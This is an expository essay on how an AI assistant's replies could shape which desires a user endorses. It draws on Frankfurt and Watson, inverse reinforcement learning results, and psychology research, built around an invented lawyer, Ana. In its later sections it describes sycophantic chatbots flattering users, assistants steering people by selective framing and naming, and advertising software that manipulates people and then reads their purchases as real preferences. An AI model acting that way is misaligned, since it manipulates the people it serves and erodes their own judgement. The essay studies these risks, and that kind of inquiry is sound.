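# How AI Assistants Can Shape Which Desires Their Users Endorse

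## What does it mean to endorse a desire?

An AI assistant is a conversational system, built on a large language model, that people use for help or advice. Many of their questions are practical, but some are about themselves, such as whether an ambition is worth the sacrifices it requires or whether a recurring wish deserves attention. An answer to such a question can change which desires the person is prepared to act on, even if it doesn't change the facts. A person endorses a desire when they judge that it is theirs to act on, rather than an impulse to resist. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what that judgement consists of and why it should have any authority over the desire.

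An invented case shows why the question comes up with assistants. Ana, a lawyer, has just finished a long trial. She sleeps badly and keeps wanting to quit and paint, as she did seriously before law school. She asks an assistant what to make of this. The assistant could say that the wish comes from burnout, since exhausted people often long to escape, and that she should rest before she trusts the feeling. Or it could say that the wish reflects who she is, since it has come back every few years for most of her life. Ana is exhausted and the wish is an old one, so neither reply states a falsehood. Yet the first invites her to side with her desire to stay at the firm, and the second invites her to side with her desire to leave.

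The burnout reply treats the longing as a bias, something that systematically influences Ana's choices but that she would not count as a reason. The other reply treats it as a sign of a value, a lasting principle she uses to judge many situations.

### Desires about desires

Most modern discussion starts from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Watson's anthology *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, such as to quit, to paint, or to make partner. People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack some other desire. His example is a physician who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving so as to understand them better. The physician wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and he might sensibly lock the supply away before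 the craving starts.

Frankfurt cares most about a stronger case, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He calls this a second-order volition, and he calls a creature without any, such as an animal or a very young child, a wanton. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it has no preference about which of its desires it acts on.

Frankfurt illustrates this with two addicts who have the same physical condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it. He wants the drug, but he also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. On Frankfurt's account, the willing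 addict takes the drug of his own free will and the unwilling addict does not, solely because they take different stances towards the same desire.

Ana could likewise hope that her wish to paint will pass, or that she will act on it, while the wish stays exactly as strong. Frankfurt says in a footnote to the 1971 essay that a person may form such second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake, and that they need no moral basis. So on his account, a stance Ana takes after reading two lines of text on a screen would count just as much as one she reached over several years.

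### Watson's objection

The philosopher Gary Watson (1975) challenges this view in *Free Agency*, asking whether someone could be a wanton about their second-order desires. Suppose Ana wants her desire to paint to win out, and also wants her desire to be a dependable colleague to win out. Her second-order desires now conflict. Watson argues that a second-order desire is only another desire, so adding one increases the number of competing desires without giving any of them special standing. If settling the conflict takes a third-order desire, that desire will need the support of a fourth-order one, and so on without end.

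Frankfurt anticipated the regress. His first answer was that when a person identifies with a desire "decisively", the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question to ask. Watson calls this arbitrary. If a decisive commitment is only a refusal to consider higher-order desires, it doesn't explain endorsement. If it is something more, then the commitment itself explains endorsement, and the hierarchy of desires is not needed.

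Watson's own proposal distinguishes desiring a thing from valuing it, that is, judging it good or worthwhile. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees anything good in the act. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. People use those values and their factual beliefs to judge what to do, all things considered. They act unfreely when something other than that judgement moves them.

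This also reverses Frankfurt's order of questions. Ana usually asks first whether painting is worth giving up the law for, and any preference about which of her desires should be effective follows from her answer.

It matters a good deal whether Ana disowns a desire or only decides that something else matters more. Watson compares two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that a celibate life will be more fulfilling, but accepts that he loses something by it. The other believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, so he thinks he loses nothing. Ana could decide that painting matters to her but her mortgage matters more. If she fully accepts the burnout reply, she goes further and gives her wish to paint no weight at all.

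Watson observes in the same paper that some desires affect a person's judgement while they last, so that the person calls the object worthwhile only while wanting it. Alcohol or drugs, he adds, can have a similar effect. The burnout reply amounts to claiming that exhaustion is affecting Ana's judgement in this way. She can partly test that claim by resting for a month and asking herself again. But Watson also describes attitudes that people hold purely from upbringing, such as an aversion to divorce in someone who sees no reason to continue their own marriage. These attitudes are easily mistaken for values because people express them in moral language and feel guilty about going against them. Ana's reluctance to leave the law may be one of them. If the assistant traces her wish to paint to tiredness without asking where her wish to stay came from, it biases the comparison in favour of staying.

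Coming from a state such as hunger or exhaustion doesn't discredit a desire. Watson points out that people value a good dinner only because they get hungry, and hunger arises regardless of anyone's judgement. Exhaustion might have prompted her wish to paint, but painting might still be worthwhile for her.

Watson's account is weakest where it relies on what a person would say in a cool moment. He admits that it is "something of a fiction" to credit most people with a worked-out conception of the good life. Someone who asks an assistant which of her desires to trust probably has no settled answer that she would give if she were calmer, and she may be asking for help forming one.

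### Wholeheartedness

Frankfurt revised his answer to the regress for decades, as Peeters (2016) traces in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt compares the problem to checking a sum. A person could go on checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary if the results so far agree and there is no reason to expect a different one. Someone who reaches that point about a desire can decide, and the decision makes the desire fully their own. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt shifts the emphasis from deciding to being satisfied, which means that nothing in the person's mind inclines them to change its condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe this as an absence of "restlessness or resistance".

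In his Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) had come to treat acceptance as the normal state. People identify with most of what goes on in their minds without effort or notice. Occasionally they have a desire they cannot simply accept, which he writes gives them a problem rather than a reason. They must decide whether to identify with the desire and give it some priority, however low, or treat it as external and give it none. They are wholehearted when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by and no higher-order desire conflicts with it. This ends the regress to ever higher orders of desire, because no conflict remains to continue it.

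This does answer Watson, but Peeters argues that satisfaction is too weak a test. Ana, for example, could stop resisting a desire because she was tired or because somebody soothed her. Peeters also discusses the philosopher David Velleman's objection that disowning a desire looks uncomfortably like repression. Velleman cites Freud's patient the Rat Man, who on Velleman's reading fell ill because he acknowledged only his love for his father and refused to own his hatred. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person who disowns a desire may be fully aware of it. That seems right, but it would be little comfort to Ana if she spent ten years treating every thought of painting as a symptom.

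How easily an assistant could alter what someone endorses depends on which of the two accounts we accept. On Watson's view, a reply has to change Ana's idea of a good life, or her beliefs about how to live one. On Frankfurt's later view, quieting her doubts may be enough, and a warm, confident sentence can do that without giving any reason. Frankfurt also holds, in the Stanford lectures, that what matters is a person's present effort to manage themselves, not where their attitudes came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) lists both men among the theorists who think the origin of such attitudes makes no difference to self-government. Watson conceded in 1982 that neither account deals adequately with endorsement that someone else has engineered.

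The same encyclopedia entry also lists Michael Bratman's view, on which harmony with a person's longer-term plans matters too. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, argues that the usual theories all have trouble explaining certain people, and that "endorsement" covers two distinct things, both of which contribute to autonomy. None of these accounts should be treated as settled. But on all of them, a person can have a desire without endorsing it, and that is enough to distinguish the kinds of effect an assistant might have.

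### Three things a reply can change

An assistant's reply might change what Ana believes about the facts, what she desires, or which desire she endorses. Any one of these can change without the other two changing.

Suppose first that the assistant tells her that her firm offers six months of unpaid leave, which she didn't know. This new belief may well change her plans, but she still wants to paint as much as she did that morning, and she is no more or less sure that she should act on that desire. In Watson's scheme, her plans can change while her values stay the same because her judgement about what to do depends on both her values and her beliefs.

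Now suppose that she and the assistant spend an hour talking about pigments, north light and the smell of linseed oil. She learns nothing new. By the end she wants to paint far more, but she still regards the desire as a symptom of overwork that she ought to wait out. The conversation has strengthened her desire without making her endorse it any more, which leaves her a little closer to the unwilling addict.

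Finally, suppose the assistant tells her only that this is who she is. She already knew how often the wish had come back, and it is no stronger than before. But she now regards it as her own, when before it seemed foreign to her. Endorsing the wish means that she will now feel she is giving something up if she stays at the firm. It does not commit her to resigning, because she may still rank the wish below paying her children's school fees.

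In real conversations the three usually occur together, as they do in the burnout reply. It contains a claim that exhaustion is causing Ana's wish, which she can believe or doubt. It also suggests that a wish with such a cause does not count. She could accept the claim and reject the suggestion. A reader who checked the reply only for accuracy would examine the claim but might miss the suggestion.

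### How assistants learn to reply, and why endorsement matters

Developers make an assistant in two broad stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, after which it can continue almost any passage in almost any voice, including advice to unhappy lawyers. Then they train it on human ratings. People compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer, and the developer uses those choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which reply people would favour. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score well with the preference model. Developers now also use other signals, including automatic checks on mathematics and code and ratings by AI models that apply written principles. No automatic check exists for Ana's question. A rater can say whether a reply to her is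 clear, kind and convincing, but the rating doesn't record what she would have gone on to endorse if she had received the other reply.

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, needs some account of what people want. Requests are a poor guide because people ask for things they regret, and behaviour is not obviously better because it can reflect a bias as readily as a value. Researchers therefore often propose endorsement as the standard, meaning that a good assistant helps people act on the desires they would stand behind after some thought. This works for many requests. If Ana has made up her mind and wants help with a resignation letter, she can check the help against her own considered judgement. But when she asks which desire to trust, she is still forming that judgement, and the assistant's reply influences it. She might stay at the firm, rested and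 grateful for the warning about burnout, or leave for a studio and be just as grateful for the push. Either way, she would be judging the assistant by a standard that its reply had helped to set.

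## Can biases be told from values by watching what people do?

An assistant that asks Ana what she wants may affect her answer by how it asks, a problem it would avoid if it only watched her. If it could work out from her behaviour which of her desires express values and which come from bias, developers could judge its advice by a standard that no conversation had influenced. Economists have inferred people's wants from their choices since at least the 1930s, and computer scientists have written programs to do it since about 2000. Their methods work for many purposes, but they can't separate biases from values using behaviour alone, however much data they have.

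### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system to score as highly as it can on a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that when the aim is only to imitate someone, the inferred reward function needn't match the person's real preferences, so long as it helps the imitation. It does need to match them if the system is supposed to act on the person's behalf.

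The method depends on a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. The simplest model assumes that people always pick the option that is best for them. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, allows for random mistakes but assumes that people pick better options more often. With two options, this gives a logistic curve. If u is the value of going out minus the value of staying in, the probability of going out is 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

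Suppose Ana, still at the firm, signs up for ten evening painting classes and attends three. Solving for u gives ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. Zero would mean she was indifferent, so under the model a negative value means she would rather stay at home.

Inferring what people want from what they do is safe only if their mistakes are random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Random mistakes would not lead someone to smoke every day, so a model that assumes all mistakes are random will infer that this person wants to smoke. It will also correctly predict that the person will smoke tomorrow, so its record of predictions will not reveal the error.

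### Building in ignorance and temptation

Evans and colleagues' model allows for two systematic errors. People can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They can also discount the future hyperbolically, which in the simplest version means dividing a reward's value by one plus the delay. With the delay in days, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so a person prefers $100 today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and then switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

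In the examples, people cross a small grid to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop. The model can explain Alice's behavior by treating her as "naive", meaning that she doesn't foresee how tempting the donuts will be up close, and Beth's by treating her as "sophisticated", meaning that she does. Given a route, the program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error.

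One test used three episodes in which a person ate at the donut chain twice and at the café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts. The fuller model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, because one of the three routes looked like a detour to avoid temptation. Evans and colleagues showed the same episodes to 50 people, and 54% also judged that the person preferred the café.

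This improves on counting meals, although the human judges were almost evenly split, at 54%. The researchers also chose to have the program treat undiscounted utility as what the person prefers and the extra pull of a nearby donut as a distortion. Someone else could reasonably say that Alice likes donuts most when she can smell them, and that this is part of her tastes.

Skalse and Abate use a gym example to show how much depends on that decision. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. With hyperbolic discounting, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to a person at home, so they buy the membership. After that, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. The mathematics doesn't determine whether buying or quitting reflects the person's preferences correctly. Skalse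 and Abate also prove that, for people who discount in this way, behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best course of action. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they find that a very mild error in the behavioural model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. This is a serious practical problem because every behavioural model in use is much simpler than a person.

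### Planners and rewards

Evans and colleagues chose which biases to include. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a program could not discover a person's biases and values together without someone making such a choice in advance. This holds even if the program is given the person's policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation, so that watching her for longer would add no information.

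They then divide the person into two parts. A reward function R records how much she values each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of her rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, meaning that this planner, given this reward function, would produce exactly what she does.

Their first theorem is that every reward function can be paired with some planner to fit the observed behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Ana could value painting, money or collecting stamps above everything else, and some planner would still produce exactly what she does. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. An earlier result on corrupted rewards then implies that, whatever a system does on her behalf, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest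 possible.

Scientists deal with a similar problem all the time. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and they prefer the simple ones, a habit known as Occam's razor. A planner that ignores its input seems like just the sort of contrivance that the razor should remove. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the simplicity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Any pair that fits can be used to reproduce π, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd ones come very close to that minimum:

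- Ana values nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
- Ana values exactly what she does at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- Ana disvalues exactly what she does at each moment, and always picks the worst option by her own lights.

A believable account of Ana needs a longer program, because it has to specify her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would need to include facts like these for every bias a person has, so the razor favours the absurd pairs.

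Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Suppose we reverse the correct reward function, so that Ana hates everything she loved, and also reverse the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour is unchanged, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. Simplicity therefore gives no grounds for choosing between an Ana who loves painting and acts fairly sensibly and an Ana who dreads it and reliably works against herself.

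These claims vary in certainty. The theorem about fit is certain. The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one that gives the right answer the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a believable account must be more complex than the absurd ones, and support this partly by pointing to the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann also find that the other measures of simplicity they consider, including some that count the program's running time, don't solve the problem.

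### Two explanations of three classes

Telling Ana's biases from her values is difficult in practice because several believable explanations fit her behaviour, not only the implausible one that she values nothing. From her attendance, we can work out only the total push towards going, which is −0.85, and that total can be divided between a value and a bias in many ways.

| Explanation | Value of going | Effect of bias | Total | Advice |
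|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homebody | −0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | Drop the course |
| Inertia | +1 | −1.85 | −0.85 | Pay in advance and go with a friend |

The homebody explanation is that Ana likes the idea of painting but prefers her evenings at home. The inertia explanation is that she values the classes but tiredness after work keeps her on the sofa. Both give a 30% chance that she will attend on any given evening, so her attendance can't show which is right, even though they lead to opposite advice.

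A longer record would give a more precise estimate of the total but wouldn't show how it divides between value and bias. With ten classes, the standard error is about 0.69. If she attended 30 out of 100, it would fall to about 0.22, but any division would still fit. Changing her circumstances doesn't settle it either. Suppose the studio moves next door to her office and she starts going to seven classes in ten, which raises the total to about +0.85. On the homebody explanation, she disliked the journey and now doesn't have to make it. On the inertia explanation, the value is still +1 and the bias has shrunk from 1.85 to 0.15.

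Tiredness could even count as a bias that explains away either Ana's wish to paint, as in the burnout reply, or her failure to go, as here.

Rival theories that fit the same data are often harmless in science. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the same theorem, imagines a competitor to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions. A physicist could use either theory, because she needs only its predictions. The choice of theory does matter for Ana, because she needs advice.

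### Evidence from psychology and the brain

Knowing more about what people do than which classes they attend doesn't by itself show what they want. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to buy only small bags. The pantry detects how fast they run out and orders larger ones. More data would only help it predict what the owner will eat. To learn what the owner wants, its designers need a psychological theory of how wanting leads to eating, much as a submarine's crew needs physics to turn sonar echoes into distances.

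There is good evidence that psychology can help tell biases from values. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit which found that Facebook's feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India. When the auditors asked users what they would like to see, however, users valued posts from their own group and the other group about equally. The feed learns from quick, almost automatic clicks. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, did not show the same pattern, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Designers can therefore compare fast and slow behaviour, survey a small group of users, and use the results to correct a much larger system.

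Someone could study Ana in the same way, by checking whether she attends more often when she is rested. But this works only if her rested choices count for more than her tired ones. Kleinberg and colleagues state this assumption in a note, where they define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. Economists make a similar assumption when they picture a rational agent inside each person, with preferences that the person's biases hide. The assumption is easy to accept for the Facebook feed, since most people would disown a racial bias in their clicking. It is more doubtful for Ana, who may have deliberately signed up for the course because her parents taught her that educated people have a cultured hobby.

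Looking inside the brain might seem more decisive than watching behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, also named Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She might want his money and think she has the better cards, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. She would call in either case. But if she were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether she called because she expected to win or to lose.

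That does add information that behaviour can't provide, but it works only if we know what the parts of the program represent, and a brain has no labelled variables. A complete wiring diagram of Ana's brain on a Tuesday evening might show a signal from tiredness reducing the appeal of the class, but we still couldn't tell from it whether that signal was interfering with her values or was part of them.

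### Choices against words

Another reply is to ask people. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received the written instructions. Both then predicted the same person's choices in 13 new problems. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%, against 65% for a model given no information about the person. Two well-selected past choices were enough for the model to predict as accurately as it did from the written instructions.

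People are evidently not very good at describing their own attitudes to risk. But Ellis and Huang measure success by how well the model predicts later choices, so reproducing somebody's biases counts as success. Some of their problems tested for the Allais effects, well-known departures from standard decision theory. For example, many people prefer a sure prize to a gamble on a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when the chances of winning each shrink by the same factor. The advantage of choices over instructions was greatest among people who showed such patterns most often. Ellis and Huang first call these patterns "behavioral biases", but later suggest that these people may have more complex preferences that are harder to put into words. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the choices aren't evidence for one over the other.

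A person's true preferences may be unclear when their words and choices conflict. A developer's training methods may then determine, without anyone noticing, which of the two a model treats as the true preference. When Ellis and Huang gave models conflicting evidence of both kinds, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

### Assumptions that most people share

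People judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", since their theorem applies to human observers too. These are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and no amount of observation could establish them. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may have picked up the same assumptions.

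*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that the student was influenced by small classes rather than by a liking for names that come early in the alphabet. A standard statistical model doesn't include this knowledge of which reasons are plausible. The researchers therefore asked a language model to list reasons for many possible choices, condensed the reasons into ten themes, and constrained a preference model to explain people's choices in terms of those themes. Compared with using ten arbitrary dimensions, this improved predictions by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 points for films.

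Some participants also saw the model's guesses about why they had chosen as they did, and could confirm or delete each one. For films, this feedback didn't make the model's predictions more accurate, but people clearly preferred the summaries of their tastes that used it. They may have preferred them because they were flattering. Or they may have known that some of their choices didn't reflect what they cared about, in which case a summary could describe them better without predicting their choices better. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy by how well the model predicted choices.

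A model can also know how people talk about bias without being able to set a bias aside. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, two imaginary currencies of equal worth. That choice doesn't show a preference for Tenits, since 12 is more than 11, but the models then favoured Tenits in their own choices. They also became more averse to losses after reading research that described strong loss aversion as a bias. The instructions in that test were to answer using only the text provided, which encourages copying, and newer models may do better.

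Researchers often supply the missing assumption themselves. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes AI delegates, which copy a person's past choices, from AI trustees, which act on an inferred account of the person's welfare. A trustee has to decide which choices to discount. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) includes a benchmark for assistants that settles this in advance, because each of its 250 scenarios labels one aim as the user's genuine long-term goal and another as a conflicting immediate preference. That may be reasonable for someone training for a race who would rather stay in bed. But it doesn't help Ana choose between painting, which she has wanted to do since before law school, and the legal career she has spent years building, because both are long-term goals.

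Shared assumptions work best where nearly everyone agrees, as people do about the alphabet. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais problems. Many of Ana's friends would tell her to follow her art, and many others to keep her salary. If an assistant took the majority's view, it would be giving her other people's values.

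### Why the question goes back to Ana

Some normative assumption is needed, and the person whose life it is seems the natural source. Ana knows things her attendance record doesn't show, such as whether she felt relieved or annoyed with herself on the evenings she missed. Frankfurt and Watson disagree about what endorsement is, but both locate it in her own attitudes, so a developer or a majority can't supply it for her. She also doesn't need to describe her preferences in full, which Ellis and Huang's participants found hard. She might say that on most of the evenings she stayed in, she wished she had gone. That would be a reason to prefer the inertia explanation, and more attendance data could not have provided it.

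Treating her answer as authoritative is itself a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's assessments of their own rationality, because those assessments depend on a person's history and on how someone presents the issue. They cite evidence that even the order of survey questions can change what people say about their values. In another study, some participants reversed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

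A system that can influence the evidence it learns from could exploit this even if nobody intends it to. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising software that shows people manipulative adverts and then infers from their purchases that they really like the product. An assistant could do much the same to Ana in a single conversation. Suppose it remarks that exhausted people often sign up for things they don't really want, then asks whether she minded missing the classes. If she says no, the remark may be part of the reason, and her attendance record can't show whether her answer is true, because both explanations predict that she attends three classes in ten.

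## How could a conversation change which desires a person endorses?

If Ana's own answer is the best evidence of what she values, it matters how easily a conversation could change that answer. An assistant could change it without arguing for anything or intending to persuade her. It could give her wish a name, choose which considerations to raise, agree with whatever she already leans towards, tell her what she values, or ask her to put a view into her own words. Psychologists studied something like each of these long before people talked to chatbots, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

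### Naming the impulse

Suppose Ana mentions that she thinks about painting most when a new case arrives. The assistant could reply, "That sounds like avoidance," or just as easily, "That sounds like a calling." People try to overcome avoidance but try to follow a calling, so whichever description Ana accepts will largely answer her question.

A name can also make her stop thinking about the question too early. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) draws on C. Thi Nguyen's argument that when people suddenly seem to understand something, the pleasure makes them more confident and less inclined to keep asking, whether or not they have understood it. Osler imagines telling a chatbot about a difficult day at work and hearing that it was brave to have such an uncomfortable conversation. The user may not have thought of the day as a test of courage, but now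 has that standard for judging it. Osler's argument is philosophical and doesn't rest on an experiment, though most users of assistants will recognise this kind of reply.

Research on the "true self" suggests how an adviser might come to prefer one name over another. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, starts with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. Frankfurt and Watson would both say this is because she rejects it. Knobe then reverses the case, giving Sandra a visceral aversion to heroin that she wishes she could lose, because her friends all use the drug and she wants to fit in. She rejects the aversion, yet people tend to think that it does belong to her true self. Knobe concludes that people are judging whether the desire is good, and that Sandra's own attitude has little effect on their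 judgment.

In the experiments reported in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that participants were more likely to see a person's behaviour as reflecting that person's true self if the participants considered the behaviour morally good. Participants' own moral values also affected what they took another person's true self to be.

An adviser who tells Ana that painting is "who you really are" may therefore be expressing a view about what makes a life good, while sincerely believing they have noticed something about her. Another adviser, who admires loyalty, might just as sincerely say that the real Ana is the one who doesn't let her colleagues down. Ana would find it harder to argue with a claim about who she is than with the claim that art is worth more than legal work, particularly if she asked because she wasn't sure.

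The experiments measured people's judgements. Language models learn from human writing, but these results don't establish that assistants judge in the same way. Ana's choice also differs from Sandra's, since neither painting nor practising law is wrong. For such cases, Knobe describes a student who feels drawn to one subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she ought to study another. He reports that most people think the attraction reflects her true self. An adviser with that intuition would tend to call Ana's wish to paint authentic precisely because it persists against her better judgement, which nearly reverses Watson's standard. Watson could fairly reply that a common intuition about the true self doesn't determine which desires a person has reason to act on. But an adviser who uses everyday language about authenticity is likely to rely on that intuition too.

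### Choosing what to mention

No reply can mention everything that bears on a person's life, so an assistant has to choose what to include, and its choice can favour one side even when everything it says is accurate. The assistant might ask Ana, "Before you decide, have you worked out how you'd pay the school fees?" She would be right to consider this, but the assistant could also have asked which of her old paintings she still thinks about.

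Osler gives the example of software that turns a phone's photographs into short films. It sets photographs from years of family Christmases to sentimental music and may leave out the angry faces. Every photograph is real, but the film makes the family look loving, and Osler worries that someone who remembers the family differently could begin to doubt their own memory.

The question about fees might change Ana's value priorities, meaning the relative weight she gives to different values in a particular judgement. She still cares about both her children and painting, as she did before the assistant asked. But if most of the conversation is about money, she may well give her children's security more weight in this decision than she otherwise would.

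The psychological evidence for this is indirect. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which drawing people's attention to the reasons for a value influenced how they acted on it. It also cites an experiment in which people who had up to 300 seconds to think about something became more confident and more extreme in their attitudes to it than people who had 60. So the time a conversation spends on one consideration could affect which desires Ana endorses, even if she learns nothing new. These findings don't show that one question could redirect a career.

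Someone who wanted Ana to stay at the firm could deliberately influence her this way without saying anything false. But an assistant that brought up money in every conversation about careers, because people who write about careers usually do, would push her and many other users in the same direction.

### Agreeing with her

Ana has written three paragraphs about painting and one about the law, and the assistant replies, "It sounds as though you already know." This gives her no new reason to leave the law, but on Frankfurt's later account it may be enough for her to endorse her desire to leave if it quiets her doubts.

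Friends and relatives normally act as a check on the stories people tell about themselves. Osler writes that her sister would confirm that she is a bossy older sister but would doubt her if she claimed to be a quiet one. A chatbot often has only the information the user has chosen to give it. It may also be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering the user even when that makes it less accurate. The user may then believe that someone else has confirmed their story, when the chatbot has mostly repeated it. Osler's most extreme example is a man whom police arrested in 2021 over an attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his companion chatbot had reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed him with psychosis, so his case is a poor guide to how a chatbot would affect someone without it.

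Research on groups is closer to Ana's situation. Strandberg and colleagues describe studies from the 1960s in which groups discussed an issue and reached a joint position. That position tended to be more extreme than the average of the members' earlier views, and people who took part in a discussion shifted more than people who only listened to a recording of one. A conversation between Ana and an assistant that shares her leanings might work similarly, although an assistant isn't a group and has no prior opinion to contribute.

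An agreeable assistant tends to support whichever desire the user expresses at the time. If Ana had written on the evening she won her trial, it would have agreed that she belonged in the law. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) worry that assistants which learn to predict a user's preferences could fix them in place, making it harder for the user to notice that they now want something different. They also describe the opposite danger, that a system could exploit how changeable people's preferences are. An agreeable assistant could do some of both by strengthening whatever Ana wanted that day and then remembering it as a lasting preference.

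### Telling Ana what she values

An assistant tells a user, Ana, "You've always put your independence first." She may have said this in an earlier conversation that the assistant has stored, or the assistant may have inferred it from a few remarks or made a mistake. Ana has to judge whether it is true, and she may treat the assistant's statement as evidence that it is.

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that people often infer their own attitudes from what they have said and done, much as they infer other people's. If so, information about their past behavior, even if false, could change what they think they value. An accurate record can help. Osler discusses the suggestion that someone with depression could see from a log of their moods that earlier low periods had passed. Ana might similarly find that she had written about painting in good months as well as bad ones, which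 would be evidence against the burnout explanation.

People also draw conclusions about themselves from what others seem to think of them. Summers, Smith and Reczek, in *An Audience of One* (2016), studied online advertisements that companies target using people's browsing history. When people knew an advertisement was targeted this way, they treated it as a description of themselves. After seeing one for an environmentally friendly product, for instance, they thought of themselves as greener. The description had to have some plausible connection to their past behavior. An assistant with a long memory of Ana's conversations would easily meet both conditions, because she would know its remark was about her and would probably find some truth in it.

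The most striking evidence concerns plainly false descriptions. In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers secretly switch the outcome of a person's choice and see whether the person notices. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the others rated topical issues, such as whether governments should be able to monitor email to combat crime and terrorism.

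The researchers put the survey on a clipboard and lightly glued a paper slip with some of the statements over the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, revealing the same statements with their meaning reversed. The participants' ratings hadn't moved, so someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that they should be permitted to. The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

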